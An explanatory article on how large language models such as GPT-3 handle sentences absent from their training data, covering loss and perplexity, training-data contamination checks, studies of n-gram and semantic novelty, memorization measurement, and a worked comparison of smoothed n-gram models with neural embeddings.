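# How large language models handle sentences they were not trained on: GPT-3, new sentences and undeciphered languages

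## How GPT-3 was trained, and two kinds of new text

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its developers train it by having it predict the next piece again and again across a very large collection of writing. After each prediction, they adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it would give the actual next piece a slightly higher probability. They do not write a grammar or a dictionary into it. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in 2020, is an early and well-documented example.

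People constantly give such models text that was not in the training data, but text can be new in quite different ways. Take an ordinary English sentence:

*The beekeeper left her spare gloves on the last ferry to Tarbert.*

In all likelihood nobody had written it before GPT-3's training. An English speaker has no trouble with it, and GPT-3 would have had little trouble carrying on from it, perhaps with a phone call to the ferry company. Now take the opening of an inscription from Iouktas, a mountain on Crete, as it appears in AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026):

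*A-TA-I-\*301-WA-JA · JA-DI-KI-TU*

The script is Linear A, which the Minoans of Bronze Age Crete used. Scholars borrow the sound values for its syllables from Linear B, a related script they can read, and \*301 is the catalogue number for a sign without an accepted sound. No one has a translation that specialists accept. Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claims to have found the key to the script in May 2026, but linguists were still reviewing the claim when AI Clambake reported it in June. Few people would expect GPT-3 to translate this line just because it can handle the sentence about the beekeeper.

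GPT-3's training text may well have included this very inscription, because scholars post transliterations of Linear A online, but it almost certainly didn't include the sentence about the beekeeper. It cannot have included an established translation of the inscription. The lack of a translation matters much more than whether either string was in the training text, because of what the training rewards.

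### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token. A common word such as "the" is a single token, while a rare place name is probably split into two or three. Because the smallest tokens are single bytes, the model can take any string as input, including transliterated Minoan.

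The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) learned in training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Ninety-six layers of arithmetic then combine the embeddings of all the tokens so far, up to a limit of 2,048, to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

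Training needs a measure of how good those probabilities are. The lecture notes for Stanford CS324, a 2022 university course on language models, explain it with the sentence "the mouse ate the cheese". The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Here are some invented probabilities for it, with each word counting as one token:

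| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | the | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | mouse | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| the mouse | ate | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| the mouse ate | the | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| the mouse ate the | cheese | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.0000002, or one in five million. Such products shrink towards zero as texts get longer, so researchers take the average of the last column instead. That average is called the loss. Here it is about 3.09, and lower is better. Many papers report perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 22, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 22 equally likely tokens.

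If the last word is "invoice" and the model gives it a probability of 0.0005, the loss rises to 4.33. The loss stays finite even if nobody has ever written that a mouse ate an invoice, because the model does not look up the whole sentence. It computes each word's probability from the same parameters, which were fitted to many other sentences during training.

The Stanford CS324 notes also point out that the loss penalizes two kinds of error very differently. If a model gives a token a probability of zero and that token comes next, the loss is infinite. But if someone blends 5% of random junk into the model's predictions, perplexity rises by only about 5%, even though one in twenty of the tokens it generates would then be gibberish. Training therefore discourages a model from ruling out any token much more strongly than it discourages giving a little probability to nonsense. This is a reason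 to expect the model to give some probability to unseen combinations of words, though it doesn't guarantee that the probability goes to the sensible ones.

None of this arithmetic explicitly involves meaning. One can compute a loss for the Iouktas inscription as easily as for the mouse sentence. A model with enough Linear A to train on might reach a low loss, which would mean it was good at predicting which sign follows which.

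### What GPT-3's training text contained

The stage in which a model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of text goes by the name of pretraining, and for GPT-3 in its original form it was the only stage. The model has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI ran the procedure over 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues list the sources:

| Source | Share of training | Size (tokens) | Passes through the source |
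|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages collected through links) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 (a second such collection) | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They are not proportional to the sizes of the sources, because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better. The training run went through Wikipedia more than three times and left over half of the filtered web pages unused. The filtering kept pages that resembled a set of high-quality reference texts, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. The training data is thus a selection from the internet that favours edited prose.

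By word count, 93% of GPT-3's training text was English. At 0.7 words per token, the whole training run covered roughly 210 billion words, so the other 7% came to about 15 billion. This figure is rough, because words in other languages are split into more tokens than English words. By comparison, the surviving corpus of Linear A is about 7,500 characters, according to the South African site Stuff.

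Developers test whether a model has learned anything beyond its training passages by measuring its loss on held-out text, which comes from the same source but is not used in training. OpenAI removed near-duplicates between the held-out and training text, which matters because much of the text on the web is repeated. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 did somewhat worse on the held-out text than on its training text, but that the gap hardly grew with the size of the model or the length of training. They concluded that most of the gap came from the held-out passages being harder, and little from the model fitting its training passages too closely.

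The researchers also tested GPT-3 on Penn Tree Bank, a collection of newspaper texts that predate the modern web and that OpenAI had not set aside itself. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, against 35.8 for the best earlier model without special training on that collection. So GPT-3 predicts unfamiliar English well, even from a source that its developers did not sample, and the example about the beekeeper's gloves is easier than these texts.

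### Giving the model a task

A model that predicts tokens can be used to answer questions or translate through its prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. If the prompt contains an instruction or a few worked examples, the most likely continuation may be a correct answer to the next item. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. A "zero-shot" prompt has only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt adds one example, and a "few-shot" prompt adds as many as will fit, usually between 10 and 100.

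A few-shot prompt for German might have lines like this one from the Stanford CS324 notes:

*Mein Haus liegt auf dem Hügel. = My house is on the hill.*

After several such lines, the prompt gives a new German sentence and an equals sign, and the model continues from there. Brown and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. GPT-3 scored 27.2 from German into English with an instruction alone, 30.4 with one example and 40.6 with 64 examples. With 64 examples, it scored 39.5 from Romanian into English but only 21.0 from English into Romanian. Brown and colleagues suggest that the low score into Romanian may be partly due to the tokens, because OpenAI had designed them for almost entirely English text.

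Examples in a prompt may help by teaching the model something new, or only by making clear which of its existing abilities the user wants. Brown and colleagues leave open which of these happens in general and suspect that it varies with the task. They think GPT-3 may learn to solve some artificial puzzles, such as unscrambling letters, from the prompt, but they write that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining". That is surely right for these experiments, because sixty-four sentence pairs fill a page or two, and nobody could get a working knowledge of German from them.

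### Continuing a text and translating it

The two abilities discussed so far are continuing a text plausibly and translating it into another language. The rest of the subject depends on distinguishing between them.

Any passage of training text can both train a model to continue text and test its predictions, because the passage includes the token that comes next. GPT-3 learned to continue text well enough that people found its short news articles hard to tell from real ones. Brown and colleagues gave it the headlines and subtitles of 25 articles from a news site, none of which were in its training data, and had it write articles of about 200 words to go with them. About 80 Americans then tried to tell the model's articles from the real ones. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With articles from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time.

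That experiment measures only plausibility, and a continuation can be good English but false. The model had no access to the events behind the headlines, and the paper mentions factual errors as one sign that might help a reader recognize the model's writing.

Translation depends on a relation between two languages, which text in only one of them does not obviously contain. This difficulty hardly shows with German, because GPT-3's training text mixed languages within documents and even within sentences, as web pages do. With enough of that material, the English version of a German sentence becomes the most likely text to follow the equals sign, so translating is in effect a case of continuing text. Surprisingly little may be needed for a start. OpenAI tried to remove everything but English from the training set of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and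 the model could still translate a little between French and English.

GPT-3 would also continue the same prompt with a line of Linear A in it, because it always produces a continuation. The result would presumably resemble what English writers put in that position, such as a phrase about an offering or a goddess, drawn from someone's speculation or from translations of other ancient texts. It would have the right form, but nothing in the training would have favoured a true translation over a false one.

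Mint's *Cracking the code*, a July 2026 article on AI and ancient languages, also makes this point, saying of a model fluent in an undeciphered language that "fluency and meaning aren't the same thing". The article says that every successful decipherment has needed an anchor, meaning a bilingual text or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither. Researchers disagree about whether an anchor would still be necessary if there were millions of pages of Minoan. The question does not arise for German, because people who know both German and English have been putting bilingual text all over the web for decades.

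### How current models differ from GPT-3

GPT-3 is now a historical model, and its failures do not necessarily carry over to its successors. By January 2022, OpenAI's default models for customers were versions further trained to follow instructions. After pretraining, developers now routinely train models on examples of requests and good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Brown and colleagues had named reinforcement learning as a promising next step because they thought prediction alone would probably reach a limit.

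Many current models also write out long working before they answer, and can search the web or run code. When GPT-3 had to add two five-digit numbers and answer straight away, it got about one in ten sums right. The task is much easier for a model that can write out the carrying or pass the sum to a calculator, so that model's success is weak evidence of how well it predicts digits.

A current model can help with Linear A in a different way, by looking up what scholars have written and writing programs that search the inscriptions for a pattern. Di Mino worked in roughly this way. According to Mint, he started from his own guess that one word in a prayer inscription came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell", then used AI-built scripts to test the sound pattern against the rest of the corpus. The scripts quickly did what would have taken a person months by hand.

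## What it means for a sentence to be absent from the training data

Most long English sentences are new when someone writes them because there are so many possible sentences. A single sentence pattern with twenty places for words, and ten words that would fit in each place, yields 10²⁰ different sentences. GPT-3's training run covered 300 billion tokens, or 3 × 10¹¹. Even if a different sentence from the pattern began at every one of those tokens, the training text would contain only about one in 330 million of the pattern's sentences.

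Ten choices is too few for some places and too many for others. After "on the last ferry", the word "to" has little competition. What matters is how predictable each word is from the words before it, and Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, give a version of the count that takes this into account. Suppose that no token ever has a probability above q, given the tokens before it. A new run of n tokens then matches the run at any one place in the training text with a probability of at most qⁿ, because all n tokens have to agree. A training text of C tokens has at most C such places, so:

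P(the run is new) ≥ 1 − C × qⁿ

With q = 1/10 and n = 20, the formula gives the same answer as the pattern: the chance of a match is at most 3 in a billion. With q = 1/2, the formula guarantees nothing at 20 tokens, and it guarantees a chance below 1% only from about 45 tokens. A long enough run still makes a match unlikely, even in a larger training text. When q is 1/2, one more token offsets a doubling of the text.

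Real text also has stretches where the next token is almost certain. Merrill and colleagues therefore assume that only 90% of tokens are uncertain, each by at least 1.8 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.29. They apply this to the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and email containing 334 billion tokens, slightly more than GPT-3 was trained on. Under this assumption, which they admit may be strong, almost every run of 23 or more tokens in a newly written text should be missing from the Pile.

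### Why real text repeats more than the count suggests

Writers often reuse text, although the count treats them as choosing their words afresh each time. Programmers paste the same licence at the top of every file. Merrill and colleagues found one 64-token passage of the Apache software licence about 45,000 times in the Pile, and a 64-token piece of Linux code about 213,000 times. Encyclopedia articles also follow formulas. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) reports 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, in a collection of Wikipedia articles that researchers use to train small models. One 100-word passage occurs 56 times in that collection.

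OpenAI removed near-duplicate documents from GPT-3's training data, which shrank the data by about 10% on average. It deliberately left in many shorter repeats. Brown and colleagues looked at runs of 13 words that occurred in more than ten training documents and found mostly common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text, which they thought the model should learn.

Guesses about what nobody would write are also unreliable. Studies of how children learn language have assumed that children never hear forms such as "becomed" and "teached", so a child who says one must have formed it from a rule. McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data for the mistaken regular forms of all 92 basic irregular verbs in English and found every one. Training sets this large have to be searched before anyone can claim that a short string is absent.

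### Four grades of absence

"Not in the training data" can mean at least four things, which the beekeeper sentence helps to separate. The sentence was *The beekeeper left her spare gloves on the last ferry to Tarbert.*

| Grade of absence | What would count against it | The beekeeper sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No exact copy | The same twelve words in the same order | Almost certainly absent |
| No shared long n-gram | A long run of words in common, say eight or more | Probably absent, though "on the last ferry to" may well occur |
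| No paraphrase | A passage with the same content in other words | Probably absent, though people have surely written about gloves left on boats |
| No instance of the same task | Any example of what the model has to do with the text | Present: the task is to continue an English story |

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the choice of n affects whether a sentence counts as absent. Nearly everything is present in the training data if n is 3, but the beekeeper sentence can't match anything if n is 13, because it has only twelve words. A program that looks for matches also needs a rule for what counts as the same word, and OpenAI's ignored capital letters and punctuation.

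These grades do not form a single scale running from absent to present. The training data may well contain an exact copy of the Linear A inscription from Iouktas, but it contains no reliable example of translating the script. The beekeeper sentence is the reverse case, since the data has no exact copy of it but does have reliable examples of translating its language.

"No instance of the same task" is the hardest grade of absence to establish, partly because tasks have no fixed boundaries and nobody can search for a task the way they search for a string. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from training examples just like the test, through the same task in another format, to a skill the model must learn entirely from the prompt. They thought their word-unscrambling puzzles were unlikely to be in the training data because they were so artificial, but wrote that they could not confirm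 this. Researchers can get firmer evidence by deleting every example of a construction from a corpus and training a new model on what remains.

### OpenAI's checks on GPT-3

OpenAI made three kinds of check that bear on whether GPT-3's results came from stored text.

The gap between GPT-3's average loss on training text and on held-out text was small, so its predictions cannot have relied mainly on memorized passages. But it could still have memorized many passages, because they might barely change the average. If a model with a loss of 3 on its training text memorized 1% of that text perfectly, reducing the loss on that part to zero, its average loss would fall only to 2.97. The held-out text also comes from the same source as the training text, so a low loss on it is no evidence about unfamiliar kinds of text.

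#### Full and "clean" test sets

Contamination occurs when the training data contains test material that is supposed to be new to the model. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, are on the web or draw on web pages. OpenAI tried to remove this material before training. A program searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a benchmark and the training data, then cut each run from the training data along with a 200-character window around it. If this split a document into more than ten pieces, the program discarded the whole document.

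But the program had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books, and by the time OpenAI found out, it had trained the model and could not afford to do so again. Brown and colleagues therefore tried to estimate how much the remaining overlap had affected the scores. They marked a test example as dirty if it shared a run of N words with any training document, and as clean otherwise. N was between 8 and 13 for ordinary tests, depending on the length of the examples. Then they compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the clean examples alone. Here are five of the results:

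| Test | Share marked dirty | Score on all examples | Score on clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| German to English translation | 25% | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |

The scores come from separate runs and differ slightly from those elsewhere in the paper. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their examples marked dirty, yet most scores hardly changed when the dirty examples were removed, and benchmarks with more overlap did not tend to show larger drops.

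The large drop on DROP is probably not a cause for concern. In every overlap that the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers, and the model is given the passage during the test anyway. They suspect that the few clean examples were of a somewhat different kind. The German matches were similarly harmless. None had a German sentence next to its English translation, and most were snippets of news in one language. These tests shared long n-grams with the training data, but the researchers did not find the answers there.

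The training data contained 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), though in a different format from the test. GPT-3's score fell from 88.6 to 86.2 on the clean schemas. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop to GPT-3's, which suggests that the dirty questions were easier, since a small model has much less room to store answers. The researchers could not prove this, so they marked both results with an asterisk. They left out five other tests because the training data contained almost all of their text.

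The comparison makes it unlikely that verbatim overlap accounts for most of GPT-3's scores, but it has two weaknesses. The clean examples may be easier than the dirty ones, which could hide a real effect of memorization. Brown and colleagues admit this but think it unlikely, because so many of the differences in score were close to zero. The more serious weakness is that a search for long shared n-grams misses paraphrases, so the training data may still contain the answer to a clean example in different words.

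#### The search for arithmetic problems

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 2,000 random additions of numbers with up to three digits, and 2,000 subtractions. They then searched the training data for the problems themselves, in forms such as "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456", and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 had answered 80.2% of the additions correctly, or about 1,600.

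The search would have missed a sum set out in a column, in a row of a table or invoice, or with its two numbers in the opposite order. But to account for the correct answers, those forms would have to contain nearly a hundred times as many of the test problems as the search found, which seems implausible. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggests that it was working out the sums rather than recalling the answers.

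So GPT-3 could add pairs of numbers that probably never appeared together in its training data. That data certainly included addition, though, and the search doesn't show how general GPT-3's method was. A model could combine stored facts about pairs of digits without having a procedure that works for numbers of any length. GPT-3's accuracy did fall to about 25% on four-digit numbers.

### How much generated text is copied

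Researchers can also measure how much of a model's writing comes word for word from its training data, but they need access to that data. McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-2 because its training set, of 7.7 billion words, was the largest they could get access to. They also tested three smaller models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Their set of analyses is called RAVEN.

The researchers gave each model the first 500 or so words of a document from its test set and had it write roughly the next 1,000. Then they counted how many of the n-grams it wrote were new. Human writers repeat familiar phrases too, so the researchers did the same count for the original text that followed each opening, as a baseline for judging whether a model's repetition was a sign of copying or just ordinary English.

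In every model's text, most runs of five or more words were new. On the Wikipedia data, 6% of two-word runs in the human text were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For three-word runs, the figures were 31% and 17% to 22%. The models thus reused word pairs and triples from the training data more than people did, but combined them into new, longer runs. Runs of more than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text.

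In exceptional cases, GPT-2 reproduced passages of over 1,000 words from its training data. McCoy and colleagues think this happens mainly with text that is repeated many times in that data, such as the Boat Race formulas. In support of this, the copied 100-word passages appeared far more often in the training data than randomly chosen ones.

The study also compared sentence structures, using a program that works out the grammatical tree of a sentence. About 74% of the sentences written by one of the Wikipedia models had a tree that no training sentence had, compared with 76% of the sentences in the human text, so the model was not just putting new words into stored sentence frames. In some ways this is more informative than the n-gram counts, since a model could produce many new runs of words just by swapping one name for another.

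Novelty alone doesn't make text good, since random words would be very novel. GPT-2, for example, wrote about a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml of liquid, which is impossible. When McCoy and colleagues changed how the model picks each next word to make its text more novel, the quality fell, at least as measured by perplexity.

#### Larger models and a contaminated baseline

Merrill and colleagues repeated this kind of count on a much larger scale. They built an index called Rusty-DAWG that lets a program find runs of any length in the whole Pile. They used it on text generated by Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

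The researchers first found a problem with their baseline, the Pile's validation set, which is text held out for testing models. They took 500 documents from it and cut each to 1,000 tokens. Of these, 2.4% were exact copies of text in the training set, and 25% shared a run of 50 tokens with it. By the counting argument, runs of that length should almost never match by chance. The largest Pythia model looked highly original against this baseline only because so much of the supposedly new human text repeated the training set.

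The result changed when they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date. Of the ten-token runs in the largest model's text, 93% were new, against 98% in the later human text. For runs of 100 tokens, the figures were 99% and 100%. So the model copied more long runs than people writing independently would repeat. This raises doubt about RAVEN's finding that long runs are more often new in models' text than in human text, because RAVEN's baselines also came from the same collections as the training data and may have contained similar repeats.

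The two studies disagree in the other direction on short runs. Merrill and colleagues found that 8% of the model's two-token runs were new, against 5% for the later human text. They suggest that the larger models and data may explain this. The way the programs picked tokens probably also contributed. RAVEN's main results used a method that allowed only the 40 most probable words at each step, which excludes most unusual combinations, while Merrill and colleagues allowed any token. They found that restricted methods made the text much less novel. When the program always took the most probable token, only 69% of the ten-token runs were new.

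Larger models copied more. For each token in a text, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run ending there that also occurs in the training data. Its length averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 6.2 for the largest, and 4.7 for the later human text. They suggest that larger models have more room to store n-grams. RAVEN had found no clear effect of model size, but with a narrower range of models and far less training text.

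### New wording or new information

None of these counts would catch a paraphrase. If a model writes "the sole remaining boat to Tarbert carried off a beekeeper's extra gloves", a search for long n-grams will call it new even if the training data contain the beekeeper sentence. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, try to measure whether the information itself is new. They define the novelty of a generated text y as its distance from the nearest document d in the training corpus:

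novelty(y) = smallest value, over all d, of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))

Here φ is a separate model that turns a passage into an embedding, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The distance should be near zero for a close paraphrase.

Comparing every text in detail with a whole training corpus would take too long, so the researchers first retrieve the 100 passages that look most similar, then compare them more carefully in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. The raw similarities depend on the length and subject of the text, so the last step is to divide them by the typical similarity of human-written text that was not in the corpus. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as comparable human text is, and a higher score means it is closer.

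Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When continuing a human document, SmolLM produced text that scored about 1, while SmolLM2's text was slightly less novel than the human text. Both stayed closer to their training data when they had no document to continue. Correct answers to mathematical word problems also stayed relatively close to the training data, presumably because a simple calculation can be set out in only so many ways. Versions trained further to follow instructions gave more novel answers than the original models.

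Their example of this last result also shows how hard the result is to interpret. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the original model answered that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The instruction-trained model warned that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51. The researchers count both answers as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through. An answer can be further from the training data because it is more alarming or longer, and neither makes it better evidence of generalization.

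This is still the only method here that directly addresses the "no paraphrase" grade, and it shows that the grade has no sharp boundary. The beekeeper sentence would have some nearest neighbour in GPT-3's training data, perhaps a post about an umbrella on a train, and someone would have to decide whether that was close enough to count as a paraphrase. Davydov and colleagues also used models that are tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and leave open what happens in much larger ones.

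### How researchers measure memorization

The studies of copying look at what a model happens to write. A model may have stored much more, and one way to find out is to prompt it with the beginning of a training passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when prompted with a run of k tokens that comes directly before it in the training data. The program takes the most probable token at each step, so the output doesn't depend on chance. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

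They applied this to GPT-Neo, a family of open models that learned from the Pile, and required the next 50 tokens to match exactly. They found three regularities:

- A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced more of the sample, by 19 percentage points.
- Passages that occur more often in the training data were more likely to be extractable.
- Longer prompts brought out more. The model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

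The sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so these percentages don't apply to the whole training set. Carlini and colleagues estimate that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has memorized at least 1% of its training set, the Pile. By the earlier calculation, memorizing that much would barely affect a model's average loss.

An exact continuation does not prove that the model stored the passage, since any decent model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4". To allow for this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The difference is a reasonable estimate of the share of passages GPT-Neo could complete only because they were in its training data.

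Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, build this kind of comparison into the definition. They start from the fact that a good predictor can compress text: the more probable a model makes a passage, the fewer bits a program needs to encode it with the model's help. The number of bits is −log₂ p(x), which is the loss summed over the passage, with logarithms to base 2. They compare the model under study with a reference model, a larger one that has learned from much more text and stands in for general knowledge of the language:

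memorization of x = −log₂ p_ref(x) − (−log₂ max{p(x), p_ref(x)})

Suppose the reference model needs 70 bits to encode the beekeeper sentence. If the model under study needs only 25, it has 45 bits of information about this sentence in particular. If it needs 75, the result is zero, because the formula does not allow negative values. Morris and colleagues call this quantity unintended memorization, and they count a model's information about the language in general as generalization. A model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ should not count as having memorized a page that states the answer.

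The method depends on a good reference model. The one used was trained on a larger set of text that included the smaller model's training data, so it may have memorized some of the same passages. That would make the measured memorization too low.

### How memorization and generalization coexist

Random data has no patterns to generalize from, so everything a model learns about it must be memorization. Morris and colleagues used this to measure how much a model can memorize. They trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of random tokens and calculated how many bits each model had stored. The total rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

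They then switched to real text. With a small training set, the models memorized individual passages. Once the text held more information than a model had room for, the model memorized particular passages less and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Around the same point, the loss on unseen text, which had been getting worse, began to improve again. This makes sense because a model with too little room for every sentence about ferries can reduce its loss further by learning what those sentences have in common.

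If GPT-3 can also store 3.6 bits per parameter, its 175 billion parameters could hold about 630 billion bits, or 79 gigabytes. That is 2.1 bits for each of the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. Its perplexity of 20.5 on newspaper text means that the text contained an average of about 4.4 bits per token that GPT-3 could not predict. If its training text was roughly as unpredictable, GPT-3 could not have stored all of it, even by using its knowledge of English to compress the text and all its capacity to store it. This calculation is rough because Morris and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

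The figure of 3.6 bits may not hold for other models either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies Morris and colleagues' approach to a different family of small models, trained on random labels, and reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. The paper presents this as the amount the models stored, not the most they could store. A lower capacity would leave GPT-3 even less room to store its training text, but neither experiment sets a firm limit for a model of its size.

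GPT-3 has room to store many individual passages, and Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that those repeated most often in the training data are the most likely to be stored. GPT-3 may well have stored the Apache licence word for word, but it had no stored copy of the beekeeper sentence, so it could continue that sentence only by using what it had learned from others.

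## Why similarity to known sentences helps with a new one

The simplest way for a model to learn from other sentences is to count which words follow which. N-gram models do this, and they were the standard kind of language model until neural networks replaced them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, give the basic estimate for a model that looks back one word:

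P(word | previous word) = (occurrences of the pair) / (occurrences of the previous word)

Suppose the entire training text is four short sentences:

- the cat walks
- the cat sleeps
- the dog sleeps
- the invoice arrives

"Cat" occurs twice and "walks" follows it once, so the probability of "walks" after "cat" is 1/2. "Walks" never follows "dog", so its probability after "dog" is 0. That zero makes the probability of the whole sentence "the dog walks" 0, the same as for "the invoice walks" and "the dog the". The loss on any text containing "the dog walks" is therefore infinite.

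Collecting more text helps less than one might hope. Jurafsky and Martin show how often pairs of eight words occur in 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide in Berkeley. They chose words that go together, such as "eat", "Chinese" and "food", yet half of the 64 possible pairs never occur. Longer sequences make the problem much worse. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues point out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003) that a full table for ten-word sequences, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would need about 10⁵⁰ numbers.

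### What smoothing repairs

The standard remedy is smoothing, which takes a little probability from the word sequences in the training text and gives it to the others. The crudest method adds one to every count. There are seven different words in the toy text, so the total for each previous word goes up by seven:

P(word | previous word) = (occurrences of the pair + 1) / (occurrences of the previous word + 7)

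A better method, interpolation, mixes the estimate from pairs with the overall frequency of the word. "Walks" is one of the twelve words in the toy text, so its overall frequency is 1/12. Here are the results of both methods, with equal weights for the two parts of the mixture:

| Word and what comes before it | Counts alone | Add one | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walks" after "cat" | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
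| "walks" after "dog" | 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| "walks" after "invoice" | 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| "the" after "dog" | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The zeros are gone, so the loss is finite, but "walks" is as likely after "invoice" as after "dog". Interpolation makes "the dog the" four times as likely as "the dog walks", because "the" is a common word. Adding one also takes far too much probability from pairs that do occur. Jurafsky and Martin report that in the restaurant data it cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26.

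Practical n-gram models use longer runs of words and smooth the counts more carefully, but they still treat each word as an arbitrary symbol. In the toy text, "cat" and "dog" both come before "sleeps", which is some evidence that dogs do what cats do, but a table of word pairs can't use that evidence.

### How embeddings pass probability to an unseen sentence

Bengio and colleagues designed a model that uses the similarity between words. They argue that training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely, because the words in corresponding places have similar meanings and grammatical roles. The first sentence gives an n-gram model almost no help in predicting the second, because they share only the word "in".

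Their model gives every word an embedding and feeds the embeddings of the last few words into a small neural network. The network computes a score for each word in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score of j) over all words j)

Since e to any power is positive, no word can get a probability of exactly zero. Training adjusts the embeddings and the network together, so the model does not need a list of similar words.

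A much smaller version shows how the probability moves. Let each previous word have an embedding of two numbers, and let each of three verbs have two weights: (1, 0) for "walks", (1, 0) for "sleeps" and (0, 1) for "arrives". A verb's score is the first number times its first weight, plus the second number times its second weight. After "dog", with the embedding (1.8, 0.2), "walks" gets a score of 1.8 and "arrives" gets 0.2. If these three verbs are the only candidates, softmax gives these probabilities:

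| Previous word | Embedding | "walks" | "sleeps" | "arrives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| dog | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| invoice | (0, 2) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

"The dog walks" is now nearly as likely as "the cat walks", and "the invoice walks" is much less likely. This depends on "dog" having an embedding close to that of "cat", which training can bring about. Say that "dog" starts at (0, 0), where each verb has a probability of 1/3, and that the verbs already have the weights above. When the training text has "the dog sleeps", the training procedure moves the embedding of "dog" towards the weights of "sleeps" and away from the average weights of the three verbs:

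change = (1, 0) − (2/3, 1/3) = (1/3, −1/3)

With a step size of 1, the probability of "sleeps" after "dog" rises from 0.33 to 0.40, as it should. The probability of "walks" also rises to 0.40, although no training sentence describes a dog walking. It rises because the weights for "walks" are similar to those for "sleeps", and they would have become similar because both verbs follow "cat".

This transfer can fail if the model overfits. A flexible enough model, trained long enough on the same four sentences, would learn that dogs always sleep. To prevent overfitting, Bengio and colleagues penalized large weights and, on their smaller collection of text, stopped training when results on separate text no longer improved. A training set too large to memorize also helps.

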